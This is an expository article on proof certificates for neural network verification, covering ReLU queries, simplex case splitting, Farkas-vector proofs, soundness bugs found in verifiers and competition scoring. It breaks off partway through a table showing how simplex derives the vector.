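# Proof Certificates for Neural Network Verification

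## Neural network verification and its two possible answers

Neural network verification uses mathematical reasoning to determine whether any input in a given range can make a trained network behave in a specified bad way. The programs that do this, called verifiers, report either that a bad input exists or that none does. Anyone can check the first answer by running the network on the input the verifier found, but the second normally comes with nothing to check. A proof certificate is a file that records why no bad input exists, in enough detail for a separate and much simpler program to confirm it. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) showed in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* how a verifier can write such a file while it searches.

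### Networks and queries

A feed-forward network passes numbers in one direction through layers of nodes, or neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant (its bias) and applies an activation function to the result. One of the most common activation functions is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(b) = max(b, 0), where b is the weighted sum plus the bias. A ReLU neuron has an active phase, in which b is at least zero and passes through unchanged, and an inactive phase, in which b is at most zero and the output is zero. The output layer usually has no activation function.

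Weighted sums are linear, so the ReLUs are the only source of difficulty. If the phase of every neuron is fixed, the whole network is a single linear function. Verifiers and proofs both rely heavily on this fact.

A verification query consists of a network N and a property P of its inputs and outputs. The query is satisfiable (SAT) if there are an input x and an output y such that N(x) = y and P(x, y) holds. Otherwise, it is unsatisfiable (UNSAT).

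The property given to a verifier describes unwanted behaviour. An engineer starts from a requirement about every input. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives an example from ACAS-Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that form the field's oldest benchmark: if an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Verifiers, however, look for a single set of numbers that meets a list of constraints, so the engineer negates the requirement and asks whether the network advises "clear of conflict" for any input with an intruder directly ahead and approaching. SAT means that such an input exists and the requirement fails. UNSAT means that the requirement holds on every input in the range.

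Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the field's common query language, leaves users to negate the requirement themselves, which Cordeiro and colleagues list among its defects. If a user negates it incorrectly, the verifier can give a correct answer to the wrong question. Negation can also change a requirement's logical form. Robustness, for instance, requires that the correct class still has the highest score after any small change to an image. Its negation is that, after some small change, at least one other class scores as high or higher, which is an "or" over all the other classes. The user can handle this by posing a separate query for each of those classes, and robustness then holds only if every query returns UNSAT.

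### A query small enough to solve by hand

The running example of Isac and colleagues has two inputs, two ReLU neurons in a row and one output:

- b1 = x1 − x2, and f1 = ReLU(b1)
- b2 = −2·f1, and f2 = ReLU(b2)
- y = f2

The property requires x1 to be between 2 and 3, x2 between −1 and 1, and y between 0.25 and 0.5. The difference x1 − x2 is at least 1, so f1 is at least 1. This makes b2 at most −2, so the second ReLU outputs 0. The output y is therefore 0 on the entire input range, which is below 0.25, so the query is UNSAT.

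A verifier stores the query as a pair of ReLU constraints and a linear part, which consists of a set of equations and a lower and upper bound for every variable. Moving all the terms of an equation to one side gives a row of coefficients. These rows form a matrix A, called the tableau, with A·V = 0 for the vector of variables V = (x1, x2, b1, b2, f1, f2, y).

| | x1 | x2 | b1 | b2 | f1 | f2 | y | Meaning |
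|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | b1 = x1 − x2 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | b2 = −2·f1 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | y = f2 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | f1 = b1, only if the first ReLU is active |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | f2 = b2, only if the second ReLU is active |
| Lower bound | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
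| Upper bound | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

Some of these bounds follow from the query. Row 3 gives f2 the same range as y, and b2 cannot exceed 0.5 because a ReLU's input is never larger than its output. Isac and colleagues assume the lower bound on b2 and the bounds on b1 and f1. This choice is slightly awkward because b1 is at least 1, so the assumed limit of 0.5 already contradicts row 1. A real solver would stop there, but they continue splitting for illustration. The example remains valid because none of the later contradictions depends on an assumed bound.

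### How a verifier searches

The linear part of the problem is to decide whether some V satisfies both A·V = 0 and all the bounds. This is a linear programming problem, without the usual step of maximising some quantity, which is unnecessary for verification. The standard method is the simplex algorithm. It keeps a value for every variable such that all the equations hold, though some values may lie outside their bounds. It tries to repair these violations one after another, rewriting the equations by adding multiples of rows to other rows. It stops when every value is within its bounds, or when a rewritten row shows that some variable can never be within its bounds.

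Suppose both ReLUs in the example are active, so that all five rows apply and b2 must be at least 0. Combining rows 1, 2 and 4 gives b2 = −2·x1 + 2·x2. Simplex reaches x1 = 2, x2 = 1 and b2 = −2. But b2 must rise by 2 to reach 0, which requires a smaller x1, already at its minimum, or a larger x2, already at its maximum. This linear problem therefore has no solution. The list of row multiples that produces the equation for b2 is a Farkas vector, the basic ingredient of the proofs.

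Linear programming cannot express f = ReLU(b), so verifiers use case splitting. They first run simplex on the linear constraints, ignoring the ReLUs. If this relaxed problem has no solution, the query is UNSAT, because extra constraints can only remove solutions. If simplex finds a solution that also satisfies the ReLU constraints, the query is SAT. Otherwise, the verifier picks one ReLU and makes two new queries, one with b ≥ 0 and f = b, the other with b ≤ 0 and f = 0, and repeats the procedure on each. Every input belongs to at least one of the two cases, so the original query is UNSAT exactly when both new queries are.

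The result is a search tree. In the example it has three end nodes, or leaves:

- First ReLU inactive: b1 must be at most 0, but row 1 makes it at least 1.
- First active, second inactive: f2 must be 0, but the property needs at least 0.25.
- Both active: b2 must be at least 0, but it is at most −2, as above.

Each leaf is contradictory and together they cover every case, so the query is UNSAT.

In this version, a split to the active phase adds a new row to the tableau. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that avoids this by giving each ReLU an extra variable a = f − b, which is never negative. The active phase is then the pair of bounds b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, so a split changes only bounds. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the same technique in Marabou, the verifier that the 2022 work extended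 with proofs, and reports that never adding equations during the search cut the running time of its simplex engine by more than half.

With n ReLUs, a tree can have up to 2ⁿ leaves, which is about a trillion for 40 neurons. Verifiers therefore split as rarely as they can and do a lot of computation to tighten bounds, since a neuron whose input provably stays on one side of zero needs no split. In the example, the first neuron needs no split because its input is at least 1, so it is always active.

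Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, generalized this kind of search. They rewrite the requirement so that a single output number is positive exactly when the network meets it, then look for the minimum of that number. Branch and bound computes a lower bound on the minimum over a region. If the bound is positive, the region is safe and the search drops it. If the bound is not positive and the search has not found an input that violates the requirement, it splits the region and computes a bound for each part, which is usually tighter. A split can divide the input range or fix the phase of a ReLU. Simplex with case splitting is one form of branch and bound.

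Their small example shows why splitting helps. Two inputs range from −2 to 2, two neurons compute g = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h = ReLU(−x1 − x2), and the output is y = −g − h. The task is to prove that y stays above −5. Treated separately, g and h can each be as large as 4, which gives only y ≥ −8. A single split on g is enough to prove the property. If g is active, x1 + x2 is not negative, so h is zero and y is at least −4. If g is inactive, g is zero and h is at most 4, so y is again at least −4.

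Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, still describe branch and bound as the core of the leading verifiers. These tools differ mainly in how they handle the subproblems. Marabou can solve them with simplex, while α,β-CROWN, which won the field's 2025 competition, mostly propagates bounds through the layers on graphics processors.

### Checking the two answers

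Suppose the example's property allowed any y from 0 to 0.5, and a verifier answered SAT with the input x1 = 2, x2 = 0. A quick calculation gives b1 = 2, f1 = 2, b2 = −4, f2 = 0 and y = 0, which is in the permitted range. This check works however the verifier found the input and however many bugs it has. The organisers of the annual competition, VNN-COMP, check counterexamples in the same way. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that they discarded the output values that tools supplied with their counterexamples, ran the networks on the supplied inputs and went by the result.

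UNSAT is a claim about every point in a rectangle of inputs, so running the network cannot confirm it. Even a million runs leave infinitely many points untried. A verifier has to prove that no counterexample can exist, but a user who sees only the answer cannot tell whether it did so or just failed to find one. The new version of the query standard, *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), still has a solver either produce a satisfying assignment or judge the query unsatisfiable without giving evidence.

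VNN-COMP has the same imbalance. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so when tools disagree, Kaulen and colleagues count a reported violation as wrong unless the tool that reported it produces a valid counterexample. The rule is sensible, since only a tool reporting a violation has evidence it could produce. But a false UNSAT would still earn full marks as long as no competitor found a counterexample.

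Part of this asymmetry comes from the problem itself. Verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks and properties that consist only of upper and lower bounds. "Yes" answers to such problems always have short evidence, which here is the input. It is an open question whether "no" answers always do too (does NP equal coNP?), and Isac and colleagues point out that a general method for producing short UNSAT proofs would settle it. UNSAT proofs may therefore be exponential in the number of neurons in the worst case.

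### Proof certificates, checkers and trust

The idea of asking for evidence along with an answer is older than neural network verification. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes certifying algorithms, which return a witness with each output. A separate checker reads the input, the output and the witness. If it accepts, the user can rely on the output even if the algorithm has bugs. If it rejects, either the output is wrong or the witness is bad, and the user can't tell which from the rejection alone.

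When a verifier answers UNSAT, the witness is the proof certificate, or proof for short. The proof checker is the program that reads the query and the proof, then accepts or rejects the proof. A rejected proof is not evidence that a bad input exists, because the query may well be UNSAT even if the proof is faulty.

Machine learning papers often use "certificate" to mean a guaranteed radius around an input within which a prediction cannot change. Randomized smoothing, a common source of these guarantees, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority vote. *RRISE* (2026) restates the basic result that if the winning class has probability p above one half under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the vote does not change within a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. This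 radius is a claim about the classifier, whereas a proof certificate is the reasoning behind a claim, written in a form a machine can check.

A verifier is sound if it never answers UNSAT when a bad input exists, and a checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of UNSAT when a bad input exists. Rejecting valid proofs makes a checker less useful but not unsound. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), which studies certificates for logic solvers rather than neural networks, likewise says that such rejections reduce coverage but do not affect soundness.

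The trusted base is everything a user must assume is correct in order to rely on an UNSAT answer. Without a proof, it includes the whole verifier, with its preprocessing, simplex engine, bound tightening and rounded arithmetic. With a proof, it shrinks to the checker, the code that reads the network and the property, the compiler and machine underneath, and the property itself, which somebody may have negated by hand. A smaller base is easier to get right, but it is not guaranteed to be correct. Philipp found soundness defects in five solvers and three proof checkers.

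## Wrong answers from verifiers and the case for checkable proofs

Researchers have found soundness defects in neural network verifiers too, including some of the best-known tools. Some are ordinary programming mistakes, such as a wrong assumption about how a layer works. Others come from rounding, because most verifiers calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits.

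### A programming error

A false UNSAT is hard to catch, because somebody has to know of a bad input that the verifier missed. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted such inputs themselves. They trained each small classifier on random data to misclassify ten chosen inputs but resist attack algorithms that search for misclassified inputs. The chosen inputs lay near the edge of the permitted region, and the network got them wrong only by a small margin, so the quick search that most verifiers run first would probably miss them. Zhou and colleagues then ran much stronger attacks and discarded every query on which an attack succeeded. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. The correct answer to all 206 queries is SAT, so any UNSAT is an error.

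Three of the four verifiers they tested made such errors. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

| Verifier | False UNSAT answers | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
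| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh activation, vision transformer |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | |

The last two verifiers could not run the vision transformers, so they were tested on only 186 of the queries. No verifier gave a false UNSAT on the 137 queries about plain convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks.

Zhou and colleagues traced the average-pooling errors to a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average of each window. The stride is the distance the window moves each time, and the windows overlap if it is smaller than their width. auto_LiRPA computed bounds as if the stride always equaled the window's width, so it gave wrong bounds without warning when the two differed. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's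 developers suspected a fault in how their tool used the commercial solver Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

### A rounding error

Numbers in double precision, the usual floating-point format for this work, have 53 binary digits. Around 10¹⁷, neighbouring numbers are 16 apart, so 10¹⁷ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁷. The order of the terms can therefore change the result of a sum. Evaluated from left to right, 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1 gives 1, but 10¹⁷ + 1 − 10¹⁷ gives 0.

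*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to one of two classes. For inputs below 0.5, one neuron adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is a huge weight. The result should be 1, which puts these inputs in the first class. If a solver adds the terms in the wrong order, it gets 0, and the network appears never to choose the first class.

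They targeted MIPVerify, a verifier that rewrites the query as an optimisation problem and passes it to a general-purpose solver. They asked whether any input in the range gets a different class from 0.75. The correct answer is SAT, because inputs below 0.5 get a different class. They tried 500 values of another weight with 17 values of ω, from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰. MIPVerify answered UNSAT for every combination, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK. This answer is wrong for the network in exact arithmetic. It is also wrong for the network as it runs, because the running network adds the 1 last.

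They also used the trick to hide a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to the digit it would otherwise predict. The verifier had to consider changes of up to 0.1 to every pixel, which is enough to trigger the backdoor on any image. It should therefore have found a misclassification for every test image, but it found one for only 4.38 percent, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

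Weights of 10¹⁷ look suspicious, but an attacker can spread them over many layers. With 20 or 50 extra layers, the attack still succeeded every time for ω above 2⁵⁴. A simple defence is to change every weight randomly by about one part in a billion. The two huge weights then no longer cancel, so either the backdoor stops working or the verifier detects it on nearly all images. This stops one attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

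The experiment shows that an attacker can cause a false UNSAT at will. It provides little evidence of how often rounding causes wrong answers about ordinary networks, though Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, mention earlier benchmark studies in which MIPVerify and Reluplex, the predecessor of Marabou, were occasionally wrong. Rounding in the deployed network is a separate problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that it affects even verifiers that handle their own rounding correctly.

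### What the competition records show

VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for an incorrect one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,135 incorrect results on the main set of benchmarks. Agate, an early prototype, produced 955 of them, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58. Five other tools produced the remaining 28. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one incorrect answer and 3,164 correct ones.

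The published totals count false UNSAT answers together with reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate produced no valid counterexamples on these benchmarks, so many of its penalties may be of the second kind.

The 2025 figures are more informative because Kaulen and colleagues scored that competition twice. They had noticed that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. The first scoring accepted only counterexamples that violated the property with no numerical tolerance when the organisers ran them, and it produced 62 incorrect results. The second allowed an error of one millionth and produced 495. For every tool, the rise in incorrect results equals the fall in accepted UNSAT answers, so all 433 additional incorrect results are UNSAT answers that conflict with a borderline counterexample.

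Probably not all of these answers were wrong. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance slightly loosens a query's limits, which can make an UNSAT query SAT. The 2026 rules therefore let a counterexample overturn another tool's UNSAT answer only if it meets every constraint exactly. A counterexample that misses an output constraint by at most 0.0001 still earns points but can't overturn the answer.

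A false UNSAT is recorded as wrong only if a competitor exposes it, so it gains points on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one in 16. Zhou and colleagues report that in 2023 Marabou answered UNSAT on every query of a vision-transformer benchmark. No participant had a counterexample, and the unsoundness was discovered only later. In 2026 a tool called ACT answered UNSAT on all 200 queries of a vision-transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN did so on 123 and no tool found a counterexample. ACT may simply have a better method for these networks, but without proofs the organizers cannot tell whether its answers are correct.

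VNN-COMP does not require tools to provide proofs for their UNSAT answers. In 2026, the organisers accepted about 13,200 such answers on the main benchmarks, counting each tool's answers separately. The 2025 and 2026 reports both describe requiring proofs as a longer-term goal.

### Testing and comparing verifiers

The easiest remedy is to test verifiers on queries with known answers. VNN-COMP now includes a version of SoundnessBench, on which α,β-CROWN got its only incorrect result of 2026. It also includes SAT ReLU, which consists of 100 logical formulas rewritten as networks, half of them satisfiable and half not. Such tests work on any verifier, even one whose source code is secret. ACT also tests itself by running the network on sample inputs and checking that the results lie within the bounds it has computed.

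Testing can reveal bugs in a verifier but can't prove that there are none. The pooling error appeared only in networks whose pooling stride differed from the window width, so a test set without such networks would have missed it. SoundnessBench also deliberately uses small networks, because verifiers often time out on larger ones and a timeout gives no evidence about soundness.

A user can also run several verifiers and compare their answers. This multiplies the computation required and does not help with the hardest queries, which only one tool may be able to answer. Agreement is also limited evidence, because different verifiers can make the same mistake. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on the same networks because they shared a library. Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK are separate programs, but Zombori and colleagues built networks that made all three give wrong answers, because all three relied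 on rounded arithmetic. If the tools disagree and none has a valid counterexample, the user still doesn't know which is right.

### Proving the verifier correct

A more ambitious remedy is to prove once and for all that the verifier never gives a false UNSAT. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents such a proof for a program that checks robustness. The program is written in Dafny, a language whose tools prove that code meets its specification.

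Their program first computes, for each pair of classes, a limit L on how fast the difference between the two scores can change as the input moves. An input change of size ε can alter that difference by at most ε·L. If the winning class leads another by 2 points and L is 4, the other class cannot overtake it for any change smaller than 0.5. The program declares a prediction robust if the winner's lead over every other class is greater than ε·L for that pair. It uses exact fractions for this calculation, which avoids rounding errors.

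Tobler and colleagues also found three flaws in an earlier, unverified program that used the same approach. One bug made it calculate limits that were far too small for networks with small weights. To exploit it, they repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially the same. The program then reported that the network was correct and robust on 98.42 percent of 10,000 test images. For 8,682 of these images, they found misclassified inputs within the supposedly safe distance. A second bug made the program report a prediction as robust whenever all the class scores were equal, and rounding caused the third flaw.

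A proof that the program is correct covers every answer it gives, with no extra work for each query. The main drawback is the effort of writing the proof. Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much work as writing it, and they consider the usual verifiers too complex to prove correct. They chose a method simple enough to verify, but it handles only fully connected ReLU networks and only robustness. If the limit L is too loose, the method can't confirm that a robust prediction is robust, and it has no case splits to fall back on. A faster or more precise version would need a new proof.

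Another option is to prove the correctness of only the mathematical rules that a verifier uses to calculate bounds. Suppose a ReLU's input b lies between −1 and 3. A common rule bounds the output from above by the straight line ¾(b + 1), which is correct over the whole range. If a programmer forgets the constant and writes ¾b, the rule gives 2.25 at b = 3, where the true output is 3. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduces a language in which such rules take tens of lines, instead of the thousands in existing libraries, and a tool that checks them automatically. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) extends the check to networks with any number of layers. The method proves a rule sound or finds a bug in it, which takes much less work than verifying a whole program. But the proof applies only to the rule as written in that language, so a separate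 hand-written implementation could still contain a mistake like the one in auto_LiRPA.

### Checking a proof of each answer

The remaining remedy is to leave the verifier as it is and check a proof of each UNSAT answer. This approach has worked well in SAT solving, which determines whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. A SAT solver records each new fact it derives. Suppose the formula requires "a or b" and also "a or not b", and the solver records that a must be true. To check this step, the checker assumes that a is false. The first requirement then makes b true and the second makes it false. This contradiction shows that the step is valid. The checker repeats this for each recorded fact until the facts directly contradict each other. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found them.

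In 2013 the SAT Competition introduced tracks in which an UNSAT answer counted only with a proof, and it later required proofs in its main track. Each UNSAT answer then tested the solver, even when nobody knew the right answer beforehand. Developers could add complicated new techniques without asking users to trust more code. Proofs also made very large results credible. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to show that if the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 are split into two groups, at least one group must contain a solution of a² + b² = c². Their proof was about 200 terabytes, and a checker confirmed it.

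SMT solvers extend SAT solving with arithmetic and other theories, and Marabou's method grew out of this work. Proofs have developed more slowly for SMT than for SAT because each theory needs its own rules. The main benefit of SMT proofs so far is that proof assistants, programs for writing fully checked mathematics, can use a solver's result without trusting the solver. For linear arithmetic, the proof is a list of multipliers, as it is in neural network verification.

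A neural network verifier can have tens of thousands of lines of code and may call a commercial solver whose code is secret. But if a bad input exists, there is no valid proof of UNSAT, so a sound proof checker must reject whatever the verifier produces, whether the cause is a bug, a rounding error or an attack. For example, a checker that calculated exactly would reject any proof of UNSAT for the query on Zombori and colleagues' network, because the query is SAT.

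This works only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier. If the checker had to search for the proof again, it would be a second verifier and just as prone to bugs. Checking the multipliers takes only multiplication, addition and comparison, which a short program can do. But a checker that used the same rounded arithmetic could lose the same 1 from the sum. The defects Philipp reported in three proof checkers show that checkers can have bugs too.

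Checkable proofs also add overhead, because the verifier has to record its reasoning, the proof takes up storage, and the checker needs time for every query. Zhou and colleagues add that proof production works only in a verifier that someone has extended to support it, whereas their tests work on any verifier. Proof production also protects only the answers for which the verifier writes a complete proof.

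The checker must also receive the right query. Take the small network from the previous section, with the property that allows any y from 0 to 0.5, for which x1 = 2, x2 = 0 is a bad input. Suppose the program that reads the network file drops a minus sign, so that b2 = −2·f1 becomes b2 = 2·f1. Since f1 is at least 1, y is now at least 2 and the query is UNSAT. The verifier can write a valid proof of this, and a checker that gets its equations from the verifier will accept it, even though the real network has a bad input. To catch the error, the checker has to build the equations from the original network file, using code that does not share the verifier's mistake.

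## The Farkas vector: proving that one linear subproblem has no solution

At a leaf of the search tree, a verifier has found that the linear constraints alone contradict each other. To prove this, it must show that no V satisfies both A·V = 0 and the bounds l ≤ V ≤ u. A list of numbers, one for each row of A, is enough to show this.

### The condition on the vector

Call the list w = (w1, …, wm), and let v1, …, vn be the variables in V. Multiplying each row of A by its entry in w and adding the results gives the row wᵀ·A = (c1, …, cn), which stands for the expression c1·v1 + … + cn·vn.

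The largest value of this expression within the bounds is easy to find, because the bounds limit each variable separately. A term with a positive coefficient is largest at the variable's upper bound, and a term with a negative coefficient is largest at its lower bound. The maximum is therefore

Δ = (sum of ci·ui over all positive ci) + (sum of ci·li over all negative ci).

If Δ is negative, w is a Farkas vector. The name comes from Gyula Farkas, the Hungarian mathematician who proved the original lemma. Isac and colleagues adapted it to network verification in 2022. If no variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, exactly one of these statements is true:

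- Some V satisfies A·V = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u.
- Some w has a negative Δ.

If w has a negative Δ, the subproblem has no solution. Suppose V were a solution. Since A·V is zero, wᵀ·A·V is also zero, so c1·v1 + … + cn·vn = 0. V also satisfies li ≤ vi ≤ ui for every i. If ci is positive, then ci·vi ≤ ci·ui. If ci is negative, multiplying vi ≥ li by ci reverses the inequality, so ci·vi ≤ ci·li. If ci is zero, the term is zero. These upper bounds add up to Δ, so c1·v1 + … + cn·vn ≤ Δ < 0. The sum cannot be both zero and negative, so no such V exists.

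This holds even if the verifier guessed w. The entries of w can have either sign, because an equation stays true when both sides are multiplied by a negative number.

### The leaf with both neurons active

In the toy query, the leaf with both ReLUs active has five equations, and the two splits raise the lower bounds of b1 and b2 to 0. Isac and colleagues give the vector w = (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) for this leaf. The table shows every product of a nonzero entry of A and a nonzero multiplier.

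| | x1 | x2 | b1 | b2 | f1 | f2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 × row 1 | −2·1 = −2 | −2·(−1) = 2 | −2·(−1) = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 × row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1·(−1) = −1 | 1·(−2) = −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 × row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 × row 4 | 0 | 0 | −2·1 = −2 | 0 | −2·(−1) = 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 × row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | −2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bound to use | lower, 2 | upper, 1 | none | lower, 0 | none | none | none |
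| Largest value of the term | −2·2 = −4 | 2·1 = 2 | 0 | −1·0 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The terms in b1 and f1 cancel, which leaves −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 = 0. The left side is at most −4 + 2 + 0 = −2, so it cannot be zero and the leaf has no solution.

The proof uses only three of the fourteen bounds. The bounds x1 ≥ 2 and x2 ≤ 1 come from the query, and b2 ≥ 0 comes from the split. Rows 3 and 5 have a multiplier of zero, so the proof does not use the permitted range of y. If the first neuron is active, the second cannot be, whatever output the property specifies.

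Other vectors also prove that this leaf has no solution. Multiplying w by 10 gives a Δ of −20, which is an equally valid proof because only the sign matters. The vector (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0) uses only the first row and gives −x1 + x2 + b1 = 0, whose left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. But this proof depends on b1 ≤ 0.5, one of the bounds that Isac and colleagues assumed for illustration. If that bound were wrong, the arithmetic would still be correct, but it would not prove anything about the network.

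A vector can also fail the test at a leaf that is contradictory. Reversing every sign in w gives the equivalent equation 2·x1 − 2·x2 + b2 = 0. Its left side can be as large as 2·3 + 2·1 + 0.5 = 8.5, so Δ is positive. The equation still can't hold, because the left side is always at least 2, but the test uses only the maximum. A checker that applies the test as stated therefore rejects this vector.

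Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, give an example in which every row matters. PICID is a verifier built on Marabou, and it uses the later encoding with the extra variables a = f − b. The network has three inputs between 0 and 1, and its output is o = f2 − f1, where f1 = ReLU(i1 − i2) and f2 = ReLU(2·i2 + i3). The property asks for an output of −2 or less. At the leaf where the first neuron is active, the five equations are:

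- i1 − i2 − b1 = 0
- 2·i2 + i3 − b2 = 0
- f2 − f1 − o = 0
- f1 − b1 − a1 = 0
- f2 − b2 − a2 = 0

The vector (1, −1, −1, −1, 1) combines the equations into i1 − 3·i2 − i3 + a1 − a2 + o = 0, and all the b and f variables cancel. The first input, i1, is at most 1, a1 is at most 0 because the neuron is active, and o is at most −2. The three variables with negative coefficients are at least 0. So the left side is at most 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 and cannot equal 0. The proof uses the split only to bound a1.

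### Why a contradictory problem always has such a vector

Textbooks usually state the lemma for inequalities. The lecture notes *Separation as a proof system* (Farina, 2025) give this version: a system M·x ≤ d has no solution exactly when there are multipliers y ≥ 0 with Mᵀ·y = 0 and dᵀ·y < 0. If the system is contradictory, some combination of its inequalities cancels all the variables and leaves the false statement that 0 is at most a negative number. The multipliers can't be negative because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

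The network version follows from the textbook lemma. Besides the equations, each variable has two inequalities, ui − vi ≥ 0 and vi − li ≥ 0, which we multiply by nonnegative multipliers pi and qi. When we add the results to the combined equation c1·v1 + … + cn·vn = 0, vi cancels if ci = pi − qi, leaving the constant pi·ui − qi·li. If the problem is contradictory, then by the lemma there are multipliers for which these constants add up to a negative number.

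Many pairs pi and qi have the same difference ci. The simplest choice is pi = ci and qi = 0 if ci is positive, or pi = 0 and qi = −ci if it is negative. Any other pair is larger by the same amount t in both entries, which adds t·(ui − li) to the constant, and this is never negative when li ≤ ui. So the simplest choice gives a negative constant, Δ, whenever any other choice does. The proof needs to record only w, since the signs of the ci determine the rest.

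At the toy leaf, the recovered multipliers are 2 for x1 ≥ 2, 2 for x2 ≤ 1 and 1 for b2 ≥ 0:

(−2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2) + 2·(x1 − 2) + 2·(1 − x2) + 1·(b2 − 0) = −2

If a solution existed, the first bracket would be zero and the other terms at least zero, so their sum couldn't be −2. This form has m + 2n multipliers when written out in full, so the toy leaf needs 19 instead of 5. Isac and colleagues prove that the conversion always works, and PICID uses it to write proofs in Alethe, a standard format that requires a multiplier for every inequality.

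One proof of the textbook lemma uses linear programming duality, which pairs every maximisation problem with a minimisation problem over multipliers. Lecture slides from the University of Southern Denmark apply duality to the problem of maximising the constant 0 subject to the inequalities. In the network version, the paired problem is to choose w to minimise Δ. The choice w = 0 is always allowed and gives Δ = 0. If a solution V exists, no w can make Δ negative, by the argument given earlier. If no solution exists, duality theory leaves two possibilities: either no w is allowed, or Δ has no lower bound. Since w = 0 is allowed, the second must hold, so some w makes Δ negative.

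That proof is short, but it relies on the duality theorem, which many textbooks derive from the Farkas lemma. Farina avoids this circularity with a geometric argument that applies directly to the network version when the bounds are finite. Let V range over all the values within its bounds. The resulting set of points A·V is convex and closed, and it contains zero exactly when the problem has a solution. If zero lies outside the set, a flat surface separates the two, so there is a direction w for which wᵀ·A·V is negative for every V within the bounds. The maximum of that expression is Δ, so Δ is negative and w is a Farkas vector.

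Dvorak and Kolmogorov (2024), in *Duality theory in linear optimization and its extensions*, proved several versions of the Farkas lemma in the proof assistant Lean 4 and extended the theory to problems in which some coefficients are infinite. A proof checker needs only one half of the lemma, that a valid vector rules out a solution. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, proves only this half, in nearly 200 lines including the auxiliary lemmas. The other half is that such a vector exists whenever there is no solution. If it were wrong, some UNSAT answers could lack proofs, but the checker would still not accept a false one.

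### How simplex produces the vector

A verifier doesn't have to search for w, because simplex has already computed it by the time it finds a contradiction. Simplex changes its equations only by multiplying rows and adding them together. Every row it reaches is therefore a combination of the original rows, and the multipliers in that combination are the entries of w. At the toy leaf, it can reach the contradictory row in two steps:

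| Step | Current row | Multipliers of rows 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start from row 2 | −b2 − 2·f1 = 0 | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Add −2 × row 4, which removes f1 | −b2 − 2·b1 = 0 | (0, 1, 0, −2, 0) |
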